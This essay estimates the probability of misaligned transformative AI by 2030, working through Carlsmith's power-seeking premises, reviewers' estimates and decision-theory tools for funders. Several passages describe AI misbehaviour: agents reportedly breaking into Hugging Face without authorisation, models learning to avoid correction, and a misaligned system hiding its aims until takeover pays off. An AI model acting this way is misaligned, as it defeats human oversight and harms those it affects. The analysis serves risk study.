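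Scores on the Epoch index can show whether Anthropic's acceleration is general. At the rate of the past two years, the best public score would rise by about 15 points by the end of 2027. If unreleased models are improving twice as fast and companies keep releasing them, the rise should be closer to 30. A gain near 15 would suggest that Anthropic had mostly been catching up.

Judgement is harder to measure but probably more important. METR could repeat its request for new tests of AI and see whether its staff find any useful, and Epoch could check whether a model meets its standard for employees. OpenAI could keep asking researchers where the main ideas behind each model came from. It could also repeat its question about what share of a team people would give up. If the median answer rose from 40% to 80%, that would imply agents made each remaining person five times as productive.

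The useful economic measures are the leading companies' revenue growth and computing budgets, especially in 2027 and 2028. A binding halt that covers every leading developer and lasts more than a year would lower both estimates, but further pauses by single companies would hardly affect them.

These results would tend to arrive together, because one strong generation of agents could raise success on long tasks, index scores and revenue within a few months. Multiplying a three-to-one ratio for each would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. A test of judgement deserves extra weight because agents could fail it even while the other measures rise.

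Some of the most useful evidence already exists but is not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, and the public version omits most of the data behind its main conclusions. thezvi wants Congress to read the full report and repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like that of employees, but it still decides what outsiders may see.

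## From arrival to misaligned power-seeking

Transformative AI could arrive by 2030 and still do what people want. The probability of misaligned transformative AI by 2030 is therefore the probability that transformative AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that it is misaligned if it does. In 2021 Carlsmith divided the path from arrival to existential catastrophe into six premises and assigned a probability to each. His reviewers' estimates differed from his by much more than the difference between 20% and 50%.

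### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, and that plan with an accurate picture of what power would achieve. He calls them APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Several smaller systems working together can count as one. Writing a good business plan on request isn't enough to qualify a language model, because it may not be choosing its output to serve any objective. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans ahead but doesn't qualify either, because its model of the world covers only the board.

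Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last three columns multiply the credences together, starting from 65% (Carlsmith's credence in arrival by 2070), 20% and 50% respectively.

| Premise | Credence | From 65% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 16% | 40% |
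| Difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 6.4% | 16% |
| Power-seeking: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 4.2% | 10% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

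The premises on incentives, difficulty and power-seeking together give Carlsmith's implied conditional misalignment probability:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.21

A 20% chance of arrival therefore implies about a 4% chance of misaligned power-seeking AI and about a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, while a 50% chance of arrival implies about 10% and 4%. Carlsmith chose his credences for 2070, so using them for 2030 is only an illustration.

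He expected strategic planning to be useful for many tasks, but kept the incentives premise at 80% because collections of specialised tools might do most of the valuable work without it. He found the difficulty premise harder to judge. Developers can't directly control or understand the objectives that machine learning produces, but training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. Companies also have good reasons not to release systems they distrust.

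If alignment proves hard, he thinks large-scale failure is more likely than not, because some companies and countries will be much less cautious than others. He puts the probability no higher than 65%, partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and provoke a response. He gives the premise of permanent disempowerment only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of it.

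The 21% is probably too low for transformative AI. It leaves out systems that seek power but do less than a trillion dollars of damage, perhaps because people catch them early. Carlsmith also defined APS systems broadly enough to include some that wouldn't be very threatening even collectively, whereas transformative AI is by definition able to change civilisation.

### How far Carlsmith has moved

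Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises he had changed.

The new total still sets a minimum for the risk of catastrophe given arrival. Arrival can't be more than 100% likely, so a total above 10% implies a conditional risk of at least 10%, up from about 8% in 2021. If he left arrival at 65%, the conditional risk is more than 15%. A 20% chance of arrival by 2030 would then mean at least a 2% to 3% chance of catastrophe, and a 50% chance would mean at least 5% to 8%.

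In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no deadline, so this doesn't replace his estimate for 2070, but it shows that he remained worried. He had spent much of the year working out the most promising plan he could find for aligning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He summarized the plan as either getting lucky or having weaker AI solve the problem, and working through the details made him more pessimistic.

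### The reviewers' range

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's argument, and their estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad and the highest from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The reviewers also included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who forecast some of the earliest arrival dates. The table applies some of the reviewers' conditional probabilities to the two arrival odds.

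| Reviewer | Misaligned power-seeking, given arrival | If arrival is 20% | If arrival is 50% | Own estimate of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.006% | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 6% | 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 21% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 34% | 7% | 17% | 12% |
| Lifland | 61% | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 61% | 12% | 30% | 65% |
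| Soares | At least 90% | At least 18% | At least 45% | Over 77% |

A person's view of alignment can matter more than their timeline. Garfinkel and Lifland differ by a factor of ten on the conditional probability, while arrival probabilities of 20% and 50% differ by a factor of two and a half. Someone who puts arrival at 20% and agrees with Lifland about alignment should give misaligned arrival a 12% chance, while someone who puts arrival at 50% and agrees with Carlsmith should give it 10%.

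In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares expects danger to appear suddenly. He argues that understanding 90% of how a decisive technology works doesn't give an AI 90% of its power. An AI could therefore go from fairly harmless to able to defeat humanity with little in between, leaving few accidents big enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. But he found it plausible that a model ten times the size of its predecessor would think much better, and that developers would make that jump quickly.

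Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Wallace, suspected that nobody will be able to build APS systems without understanding how their goals work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted the last premise because he thought the values of systems that escaped control would probably be only slightly wrong, and might be better than human ones.

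Thorstad gave the difficulty premise a probability of 0.1%. He wanted a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. His paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems that other researchers have offered in support of that claim. If the theorems fail, the case for power-seeking depends on informal argument and on how real systems behave. That is a good reason to distrust very high estimates, but a weaker reason to go as low as 0.1%, because a system could learn to seek power in training whether or not a theorem predicts it.

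### Whether multiplying premises makes the answer too low

Soares and Kokotajlo both objected that long chains of premises lead people to underestimate risk. The multiplication itself is valid as long as each credence really does assume that the earlier premises are true. But people find it hard to imagine everything they would have learned if those premises had come true, and they are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get beyond 53% with six premises, but can reach 73% with three:

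0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

Catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. For example, a developer with no strong incentive to build a dangerous system might build one out of scientific curiosity. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, so either he thought the premises missed about a third of the risk or he didn't trust the multiplication.

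Carlsmith checked his answer by reducing the argument to three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, but the agreement is weak evidence because he had tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent. He points out that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

Lifland's objection was that Carlsmith asks how a disaster might happen, when people should ask how the world could become safe. Safety requires that no developer anywhere ever releases a system that takes over. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of doing so. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is:

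1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If developers all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, the probability is still 5%. The true figure is probably in between, since leading developers use similar training methods but differ in how carefully they test.

These objections justify an estimate above 21%, though they don't determine how far above. Doubling it to 42% would make the chance of misaligned arrival about 8% if arrival is 20% likely, and 21% if arrival is 50% likely. An estimate of 42% is still well below Lifland's 61%, because he disagrees with Carlsmith mostly about how hard alignment is.

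### What a 50% chance of misaligned arrival would require

Someone who gives misaligned arrival by 2030 a 50% chance needs a very high conditional probability as well as early timelines. Let c be the conditional misalignment probability. The arrival probability they need is:

P(arrival) = 0.5 / c

If Carlsmith's 21% is right, the chance of misaligned arrival by 2030 can't reach 50%, even if arrival is certain. With Lifland's and Kokotajlo's 61%, reaching 50% would require an 82% chance of arrival by 2030, which means an annual rate of about 35%. With Soares's 90%, it would require a 55% chance of arrival. So the chance of misaligned arrival can reach 50% with roughly even odds of arrival only on a view close to Soares's.

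A 20% chance of misaligned arrival is easier to defend. It follows from Lifland's conditional probability and a 33% chance of arrival, both within the range of informed opinion. With Carlsmith's 2021 credences, the chance of arrival would have to be 96%.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Public estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), rarely come with a date. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, Hinton at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, at about 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. LeCun thinks AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and calls any estimate a wild guess. Hinton agrees that people are only reporting gut feelings. Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked, as the Forecasting Research Institute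 found for human extinction.

These figures may also cover different dangers. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, said in July 2025 that there was a roughly 50% chance of things going well even if humanity stayed reckless. But things could go badly even if an AI does exactly what its owners intend, through war, misuse or a seizure of power by a small group.

A few estimates do have a deadline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Carlsmith's 2021 credences would give only about an 8% chance of existential catastrophe even if advanced AI were certain to arrive, so Hubinger must think it is more dangerous than Carlsmith did then. On Lifland's credences, a 22% chance of arrival within the decade would be enough for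 a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Hubinger's estimate covers the period to September 2036. A 10% risk spread evenly over those ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030. His figure for 2030 may well be lower, because AI capable of causing extinction has to arrive first and may then take time to do so. Carlsmith's 2021 credences also give about 4% for catastrophe if arrival is 50% likely, but that figure has no deadline for the catastrophe.

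### Whether early arrival is more dangerous

The estimates so far use the same conditional probability regardless of when AI arrives, which is probably wrong. Carlsmith's 40% for difficulty partly reflected his belief that 50 years was a long time to make progress on alignment. If AI arrives by 2030, only a small part of that time will be available. He also noted that a deadline later than 2070 would raise his total, but only because dangerous systems would have longer to appear, so this doesn't imply that AI arriving later would be more dangerous.

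Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070, and that most of his hope for humanity's survival comes from the possibility of having more time than he expects. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, similarly proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world could prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

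Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers need time at each stage to learn enough to make the next generation of AI safe before they build it. AI can do much of that research, but it still needs time to do it. He illustrates the danger of rushing with invented numbers for two rival countries. In his example, the chance of extinction is 10% if both go slowly and 50% or 60% if one races ahead, depending on which one wins.

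The pace of development may therefore matter more than the date. A careful project finished in 2030 could be safer than a reckless one finished in 2036. But early arrival and fast progress tend to go together, because most routes to transformative AI by 2030 depend on AI speeding up its own development. If Greenblatt is right about the gap between research parity and top-expert AI, researchers would probably have less than two years to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

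There are also reasons to think early arrival could be safer. AI that arrives by 2030 will probably resemble today's models, which first learn to predict human writing. These models therefore start with human ideas about promises, harm and permission, and often reason in language people can read. Carlsmith gives some weight to the possibility that models simply do what developers train them to do. Research on today's models would also apply more directly to systems built in 2029 than to systems built with unknown methods in 2045.

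This reassurance is weakest in the scenarios that lead to early arrival. If developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, human text could have less influence on the model. The model could then learn that gaining access or avoiding correction helps it succeed. Waiting also has dangers. Carlsmith worries that international efforts to slow AI could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

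Lack of preparation probably matters more than training on human text, so the probability of misaligned power-seeking given arrival should be somewhat higher if transformative AI arrives early. If that probability rises from 21% to 30%, a 20% chance of arrival by 2030 implies a 6% chance of misaligned arrival, and a 50% chance implies 15%. If training on human text matters more and the probability falls to 15%, the results are 3% and 7.5%.

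### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Carlsmith gave an 80% probability to the premise that companies would want systems that plan, and events since 2021 have nearly confirmed it. Coding agents now carry out long projects, and OpenAI's researchers delegate several days' worth of work to them every day. Raising the 80% to 100% increases the conditional probability from 21% to 26%. The probability of misaligned arrival is then 5% if the probability of arrival is 20%, or 13% if it is 50%.

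The agents' unauthorised actions are evidence about how difficult alignment is. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and another incident followed in September. Gaining access without permission, as a means to some other aim, is power-seeking on a small scale. This is more serious than coding agents leaving Greenblatt's tasks half finished, and it happened while OpenAI was trying to prevent it.

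But some incidents of this kind would probably happen even if alignment turned out to be manageable. Carlsmith himself expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure. Suppose the incidents were twice as likely if his difficulty premise is true as if it is false. His 40% should then rise to:

(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

With the incentives premise at 100%, the conditional probability becomes 0.57 × 0.65, or about 37%. The probability of misaligned arrival by 2030 would then be 7% if arrival is 20% likely, and 19% if arrival is 50% likely. A ratio much higher than two to one would be hard to justify, because OpenAI was able to interrupt training and tighten its security afterwards, and the behavior of systems that people can still correct is only weak evidence about systems that might resist correction.

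Developers' own risk ratings mostly measure capability rather than misalignment. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, which bears on when transformative AI will arrive, but a perfectly aligned model could get the same rating. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. That is good news for now, but a system that can't take over may still be misaligned.

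Carlsmith's argument depends on someone deploying a dangerous system. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell, on safety grounds, which makes the power-seeking premise a little less likely. However, a less cautious developer might have released the model, and OpenAI soon launched a successor.

A company can hold back a faulty model only if it finds the fault. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system with long-term aims could behave well until openly seeking power was worth the risk of detection, which might be long after release. If later models cause fewer incidents, alignment may have improved, or the models may have become better at avoiding detection. Developers would need ways to examine a model's aims directly, as well as its behaviour, to know which had happened.

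## How a probability enters a decision

Anyone who must now fund a project, choose a career or draft a law can work out whether the difference between 20% and 50% would change what they do, even while forecasters disagree about which is right.

The standard method comes from decision theory, which studies how people's beliefs and values should guide their choices. Its main rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value. An option's expected value is the average of what it is worth in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome.

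### The break-even probability

In an early scenario, transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030. In a late scenario, it arrives after that or never. Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Option S is a short project to test the models that AI companies will release next year, and option L is a long one to train new safety researchers. S does *a* units of good in an early scenario and *b* in a late one, while L does *c* and *d*. If p is the probability of an early scenario, then:

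Value of S = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Value of L = p × c + (1 − p) × d

If one project is better in both scenarios, the funder doesn't need a forecast. If S is better in an early scenario and L in a late one, there is a break-even probability at which the two have equal expected value:

p* = (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

The funder should choose S if p is above p* and L if it is below. Raising p from 20% to 50% therefore changes the choice only if p* lies between those values. The table shows an example of each case.

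| Break-even | Option | Worth if early | Worth if late | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | S | 10 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 33% | L | 2 | 8 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 11% | S | 10 | 6 | 6.8 | 8 |
| 11% | L | 2 | 7 | 6 | 4.5 |

In both examples, S produces 8 units more than L in an early scenario. If S produces 4 units less than L in a late scenario, the break-even probability of an early scenario is 4/12, or one third, so the funder should choose L at 20% and S at 50%. If S produces only 1 unit less, the break-even probability is 1/9, or about 11%, so the funder should choose S at both 20% and 50%.

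Medical researchers have proposed the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe a model in which B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above:

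p* = 1 / (1 + B/H)

If early arrival is the disease and S is the treatment, B is a − c and H is d − b. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a threshold of 5% implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. At a threshold of 20%, leaving it untreated is four times as bad, and at 50% the two mistakes are equally bad. So the funder's choice depends on whether p is 20% or 50% only if S's advantage in an early scenario is between one and four times L's advantage in a late one. If it is eight times as large, as in the 11% example, S is the better choice at either probability.

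### What the values have to measure

The decision depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on how the four rank. In the 33% example, raising S's value in an early scenario from 10 to 20 leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the break-even to 18%, so S is now the better choice at 20% as well. Multiplying all four values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the break-even.

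Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure such values by asking people about gambles. In the 33% example, the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 2. Giving L a value of 8 in a late scenario means the funder would be equally happy with that result or with a gamble that had a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst. If she would need better odds to give up the certain result, 8 is too low.

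The values measure how much good a project does in each scenario. They leave out how good the scenario itself is, because that cancels out of the comparison as long as neither project changes the probability of early arrival. If testing models also helped companies build better ones sooner, the funder would have to decide how much worse an early scenario is than a late one and include that in the value of S.

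The values should also account for the risk of misalignment. Suppose both projects do good only if the AI would otherwise be misaligned. If that is equally likely in early and late scenarios, a higher conditional probability of misalignment raises all four values by the same factor, so the break-even does not change. Garfinkel and Lifland, whose conditional probabilities differ by a factor of ten, should then make the same choice between S and L if they agree about when the AI will arrive. They might still disagree about whether to fund either project rather than something else, such as malaria research.

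The break-even changes if early AI is more or less likely to be misaligned than late AI. Suppose the 33% example assumes a 21% conditional probability of misalignment in both scenarios. Raising it to 30% for early scenarios alone lowers the break-even to 26%, and cutting it to 15% raises the break-even to 41%. The funder has already included this risk in the values, so they shouldn't also multiply p by it. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about similar double counting, where a bad outcome is used both to define the disease and to measure its harm.

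Not everyone accepts that expected value should determine the decision. In one version of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Expected value cannot explain both choices, whatever values are assigned to the sums of money alone. One common reply is that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has turned down a certain $2,400, so the outcomes should include the regret. A funder who would especially regret being unprepared for early AI can likewise lower the value of L in an early scenario. Lowering it from 2 to −2 in the 33% example reduces the break-even to 25%. Someone who rejects expected value altogether needs a different method, because the break-even formula depends on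 it.

### The cost of acting on the wrong forecast

Suppose the break-even is one third and the evidence supports 20%, but the funder acts on 50%. She chooses S, which has an expected value of 5.2, instead of L, which has 6.8, so the mistake costs her 1.6 units. If the evidence supports 50% and she acts on 20%, she gets 5 instead of 7 and loses 2. In general, if p is the probability the evidence supports and she makes the wrong choice, her loss is:

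Loss = |p − p*| × [(a − c) + (d − b)]

The last factor is 12 in this example. A forecast can be badly wrong without causing any loss, since a funder who acts on 90% when the evidence supports 40% still rightly chooses S. A nearly correct forecast can lead to the wrong choice, but the loss is then small. If the evidence supports 34% and she chooses L, she loses 0.08.

A funder who thinks 20% and 50% are equally likely to be the right figure should act on their average, 35%. That is just above the break-even, so she should choose S, but only by 6.1 to 5.9. She can act without first deciding which forecasters are right, but with such a narrow margin she may well regret her choice later.

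### Dividing a budget

Most funders can support several projects, so they also have to decide how much to spend on each scenario. The answer depends on how quickly the benefits of extra spending diminish.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) assumes logarithmic returns: each doubling of resources adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so the next dollar does half as much good when the total is twice as large. He thinks this assumption is reasonable when nobody knows whether a problem will take ten people or ten thousand. Elsewhere, he gives the example of new medicines in the United States, where the number approved has risen by roughly the same amount each year while research spending has grown exponentially.

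Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does in a given scenario, if that scenario turns out to be the real one. Let k be the leverage of effort in an early scenario divided by its leverage in a late one, when spending on the two is equal. Let x be the share of the budget for early scenarios. With logarithmic returns, the part of the total value that depends on the split is:

V = p × k × log(x) + (1 − p) × log(1 − x)

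The best split is the one at which the last dollar does as much good in either place. If it did more good on early scenarios, the funder should move money there until the two were equal. That happens when:

p × k / x = (1 − p) / (1 − x)

Rearranging this gives the budget rule:

x / (1 − x) = k × p / (1 − p)

Spending on each scenario is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage. If leverage is equal, early scenarios should get 20% of the budget when p is 20% and 50% when p is 50%. If effort does three times as much good in early scenarios, those shares rise to 43% and 75%.

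Logarithmic returns are only a rough rule. Cotton-Barratt says returns can be higher at the start of a field and lower near its end, and cites a study that found square-root returns in young scientific fields. AI safety may still be young enough for that to apply. The table compares the best shares for early scenarios at different rates of diminishing returns.

| Returns to spending | Equal leverage, p = 20% | Equal leverage, p = 50% | Threefold early leverage, p = 20% | Threefold early leverage, p = 50% |
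|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 20% | 50% | 43% | 75% |
| Square root | 6% | 50% | 36% | 90% |
| Constant | 0% | Any share | 0% | 100% |

A change in probability shifts the budget more when returns diminish more slowly. If returns are constant, the whole budget should go to one option, so the choice is like the one between S and L.

Splitting a budget also reduces the loss from a wrong forecast. With logarithmic returns and equal leverage, a funder who spends half her money on early scenarios when the evidence supports 20% does as badly as if she had wasted 18% of her budget and divided the rest correctly. If she spends 20% on them when the evidence supports 50%, the equivalent waste is 20%. If she spends 35%, the equivalent waste is about 5%, whichever probability is right.

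This applies to a funder who provides most of the field's spending. A small donor should look at what everyone else spends. Suppose leverage is equal and the field devotes 10% of its money to early scenarios. An extra dollar for early scenarios then does 2.25 times as much good as one for late scenarios if p is 20%, and nine times as much if p is 50%, so the donor should give everything to early scenarios in both cases. If the field already devoted 30% to early scenarios, the donor should give to late scenarios if p is 20% and to early ones if p is 50%.

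### Why the gap counts as a factor of four

Going from 20% to 50% multiplies the probability of early arrival by 2.5, but it multiplies the odds by four:

(0.5 / 0.5) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 4

The odds change by more than the probability because late scenarios lose whatever probability early ones gain. When the probability of early scenarios rises from 20% to 50%, it grows by a factor of 2.5, and the probability of late ones falls from 80% to 50%, a factor of 1.6. The odds of an early scenario therefore rise by a factor of 2.5 × 1.6 = 4.

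The budget rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of leverage, so the gap between 20% and 50% has the same effect as a fourfold disagreement about leverage. Someone who says 20% but thinks effort does four times as much good in an early scenario should spend half her budget on that scenario, and so should someone who says 50% and thinks leverage is equal. This equivalence doesn't depend on logarithmic returns, because how quickly returns diminish changes the effect of probability and leverage in the same way.

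Two people who disagree about leverage by a factor of ten would therefore do better to discuss that disagreement than their timelines. Whether effort achieves more in one scenario than the other is a separate question, and the answer may vary between kinds of work.

The smaller factor of 2.5 applies to a precaution that costs the same whether or not transformative AI arrives by 2030, but helps only if it does. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 units and would prevent a loss of 10 if transformative AI arrived by then. Its expected benefit is 2 if p is 20% and 5 if p is 50%, so it is worth buying only at 50%. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss prevented, or 30%. Someone who puts p at 20% would reach the same verdict as someone who puts it at 50% if she thought the safeguard would prevent a loss 2.5 times as large.

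### When a better forecast is worth having

A funder who can't decide between 20% and 50% could pay for more research on timelines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gathering evidence before a decision is worthwhile if its expected value is greater than that of deciding now. The difference, before counting the cost of gathering it, is the value of the information:

Value of information = expected value of choosing after the result − expected value of choosing now

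The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who follows the expected-value rule. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. The rule holds for the funder because she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. However accurate the information is, it has value for her choice only if some possible result would lead her to a better one.

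Suppose the funder starts at 35% and a study is equally likely to move her to 20% or 50%. With the break-even at one third, she would choose S today and expect 6.1. After the study, she would choose L and expect 6.8 if she moved to 20%, or choose S and expect 7 if she moved to 50%. Those average 6.9, so the study is worth 0.8. With the break-even at 11%, she would choose S whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing.

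Real evidence is rarely so conclusive. In the earlier example, a result has a 60% chance of occurring if the 50% view is right and a 20% chance if the 20% view is right. If she could see immediately whether it had occurred, its presence would raise her probability from 35% to 42.5%, and its absence would lower it to 30%. The table compares this with the study and with a perfect forecast, from which she would learn which scenario she was in.

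| What the funder learns | Value if break-even is 33% | Value if break-even is 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the result has occurred | 0.24 | 0 |
| Whether 20% or 50% is the right probability | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whether transformative AI will arrive by 2030 | 2.6 | 0.65 |

A perfect forecast is worth something even when the break-even probability is 11%, because she would switch to L if she knew that AI would arrive late. Evidence that could lower her probability below 11% would therefore be useful, but evidence that only favoured 20% over 50% would not. No forecast can be worth more than a perfect one, which is worth 2.6 units in the 33% example and 0.65 in the 11% example.

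The proof assumes that gathering the information doesn't damage the options. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, so it can't be used when it's needed. Waiting to see how fast AI develops can be a similar mistake, because it uses up the time that a project for an early scenario needs.

The 33% example shows how much delay the funder can accept. The study that would move her to 20% or 50% is worth 0.8 if she gets it immediately. If she has to wait for it, S may do less good in an early scenario because less time remains. If the delay affects nothing else, waiting is still worthwhile as long as S would do more than 6.8 units of good in an early scenario, instead of 10. If the delay would halve the good S does in that scenario, she should fund S now.

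She might also gain more from studying the projects than from studying timelines. Suppose the break-even is 11%, she gives early arrival a 20% chance, and a forecaster offers to find out whether it should be 50%. Both probabilities are above the break-even, so the answer wouldn't change her choice. But suppose she isn't sure how useful S would be in a late scenario, and her value of 6 is the average of 4 and 8, which she considers equally likely. If she learned that the value was 4, she would switch to L. Finding out is worth 0.4 units to her, even if her forecast stays the same.

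## Whether the gap changes what people should do

Raising the probability from 20% to 50% changes a choice only if its break-even probability lies between the two. People who work on AI risk disagree about how many real choices meet this condition. Some think almost everything worth doing at 20% is also worth doing at 50%. Others think the forecast should determine which projects funders support, how much they spend and what researchers work on.

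### Reasons to think little changes

The best-known argument that it matters little when AGI arrives is Miles Brundage's *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), written while he worked on AI policy at OpenAI. Brundage agrees that people should behave differently if AGI is one year away rather than a hundred, but he thinks the right actions are mostly the same within a more realistic range. He says developers should assess the risks of their models more rigorously, companies should share what they learn about safety, and governments should hire competent people and start regulating in earnest. All of this is urgent on any forecast, and much of it also helps with existing AI.

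He draws partly on experience. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare much. They still had to study each system as it appeared, coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

One commenter on the post replied that broad goals may not depend on when AI arrives, but specific actions often do. For example, if AI will arrive early, a career in policy looks worse compared with technical research, because most of the influence in policy comes late in a career. Another pointed out that a talented person persuaded to work on alignment gives up other work, and that work may matter more if AI is far off.

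A third commenter cared a lot about whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or more than 10%, but very little about whether the chance by 2030 was 15% or 30%. On this view, a 10% chance this century is enough to make alignment a top priority. That is a good reason for people who say 20% and people who say 50% to agree that the problem deserves attention, but not a reason to choose one kind of alignment work over another. The gap between 20% and 50% is also larger than the one the commenter dismissed, since it multiplies the odds by four rather than 2.4.

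John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the date when AI arrives matters only if it is very close. He estimated that turning the best current alignment idea into working software, testing it and deploying it would take about 18 months. If AI is further away than that, he thought researchers should keep improving their basic understanding and looking for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. For decisions about recruiting and training people, he thought the date stops mattering beyond about five years.

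Wentworth noted that in 2022 most forecasters were very confident that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months. The two views compared here justify much less confidence. The table gives the chance of arrival at constant annual rates of 5.4% and 15.9%.

| Period from the end of 2026 | 20% by 2030 | 50% by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 8% | 23% |
| Five years | 24% | 58% |
| Ten years | 43% | 82% |

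The gap now matters by Wentworth's test. If there is a 23% chance that transformative AI arrives before anyone could put a new idea into practice, many engineers should be getting today's best ideas ready for use. At 8%, some still should, but the case for still looking for better ideas is much stronger. His limit also depends on how long he thinks deployment takes. When a reader asked what would follow if it took five years, he said he would care about the probability of arrival within roughly that time.

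Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. In 2025 she argued that a sound intervention should still be worth pursuing when the forecast changes, and that people who revise their strategy whenever a new model comes out should have planned for stronger models from the start. She has seen people give up projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster alternatives and find only worse ones. In her view, they forget that a project can do good before it peaks, and that AI may arrive later than the median date.

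Partial results make a large difference to a project's expected value. Suppose a project would do the same amount of good at the end of each of the next five years, but only until transformative AI arrives. Its expected value is 85% of the full amount on the 20% view and 61% on the 50% view. If all the good came at the end of the fifth year, those figures would be 76% and 42%.

But a move from 20% to 50% is far bigger than the frequent small updates Elmore complains about. Even the value of her own pause campaign depends partly on the forecast, because extra time to solve alignment is more valuable when researchers have less of it. A funder choosing between a pause campaign and alignment research would still want to know which figure was right.

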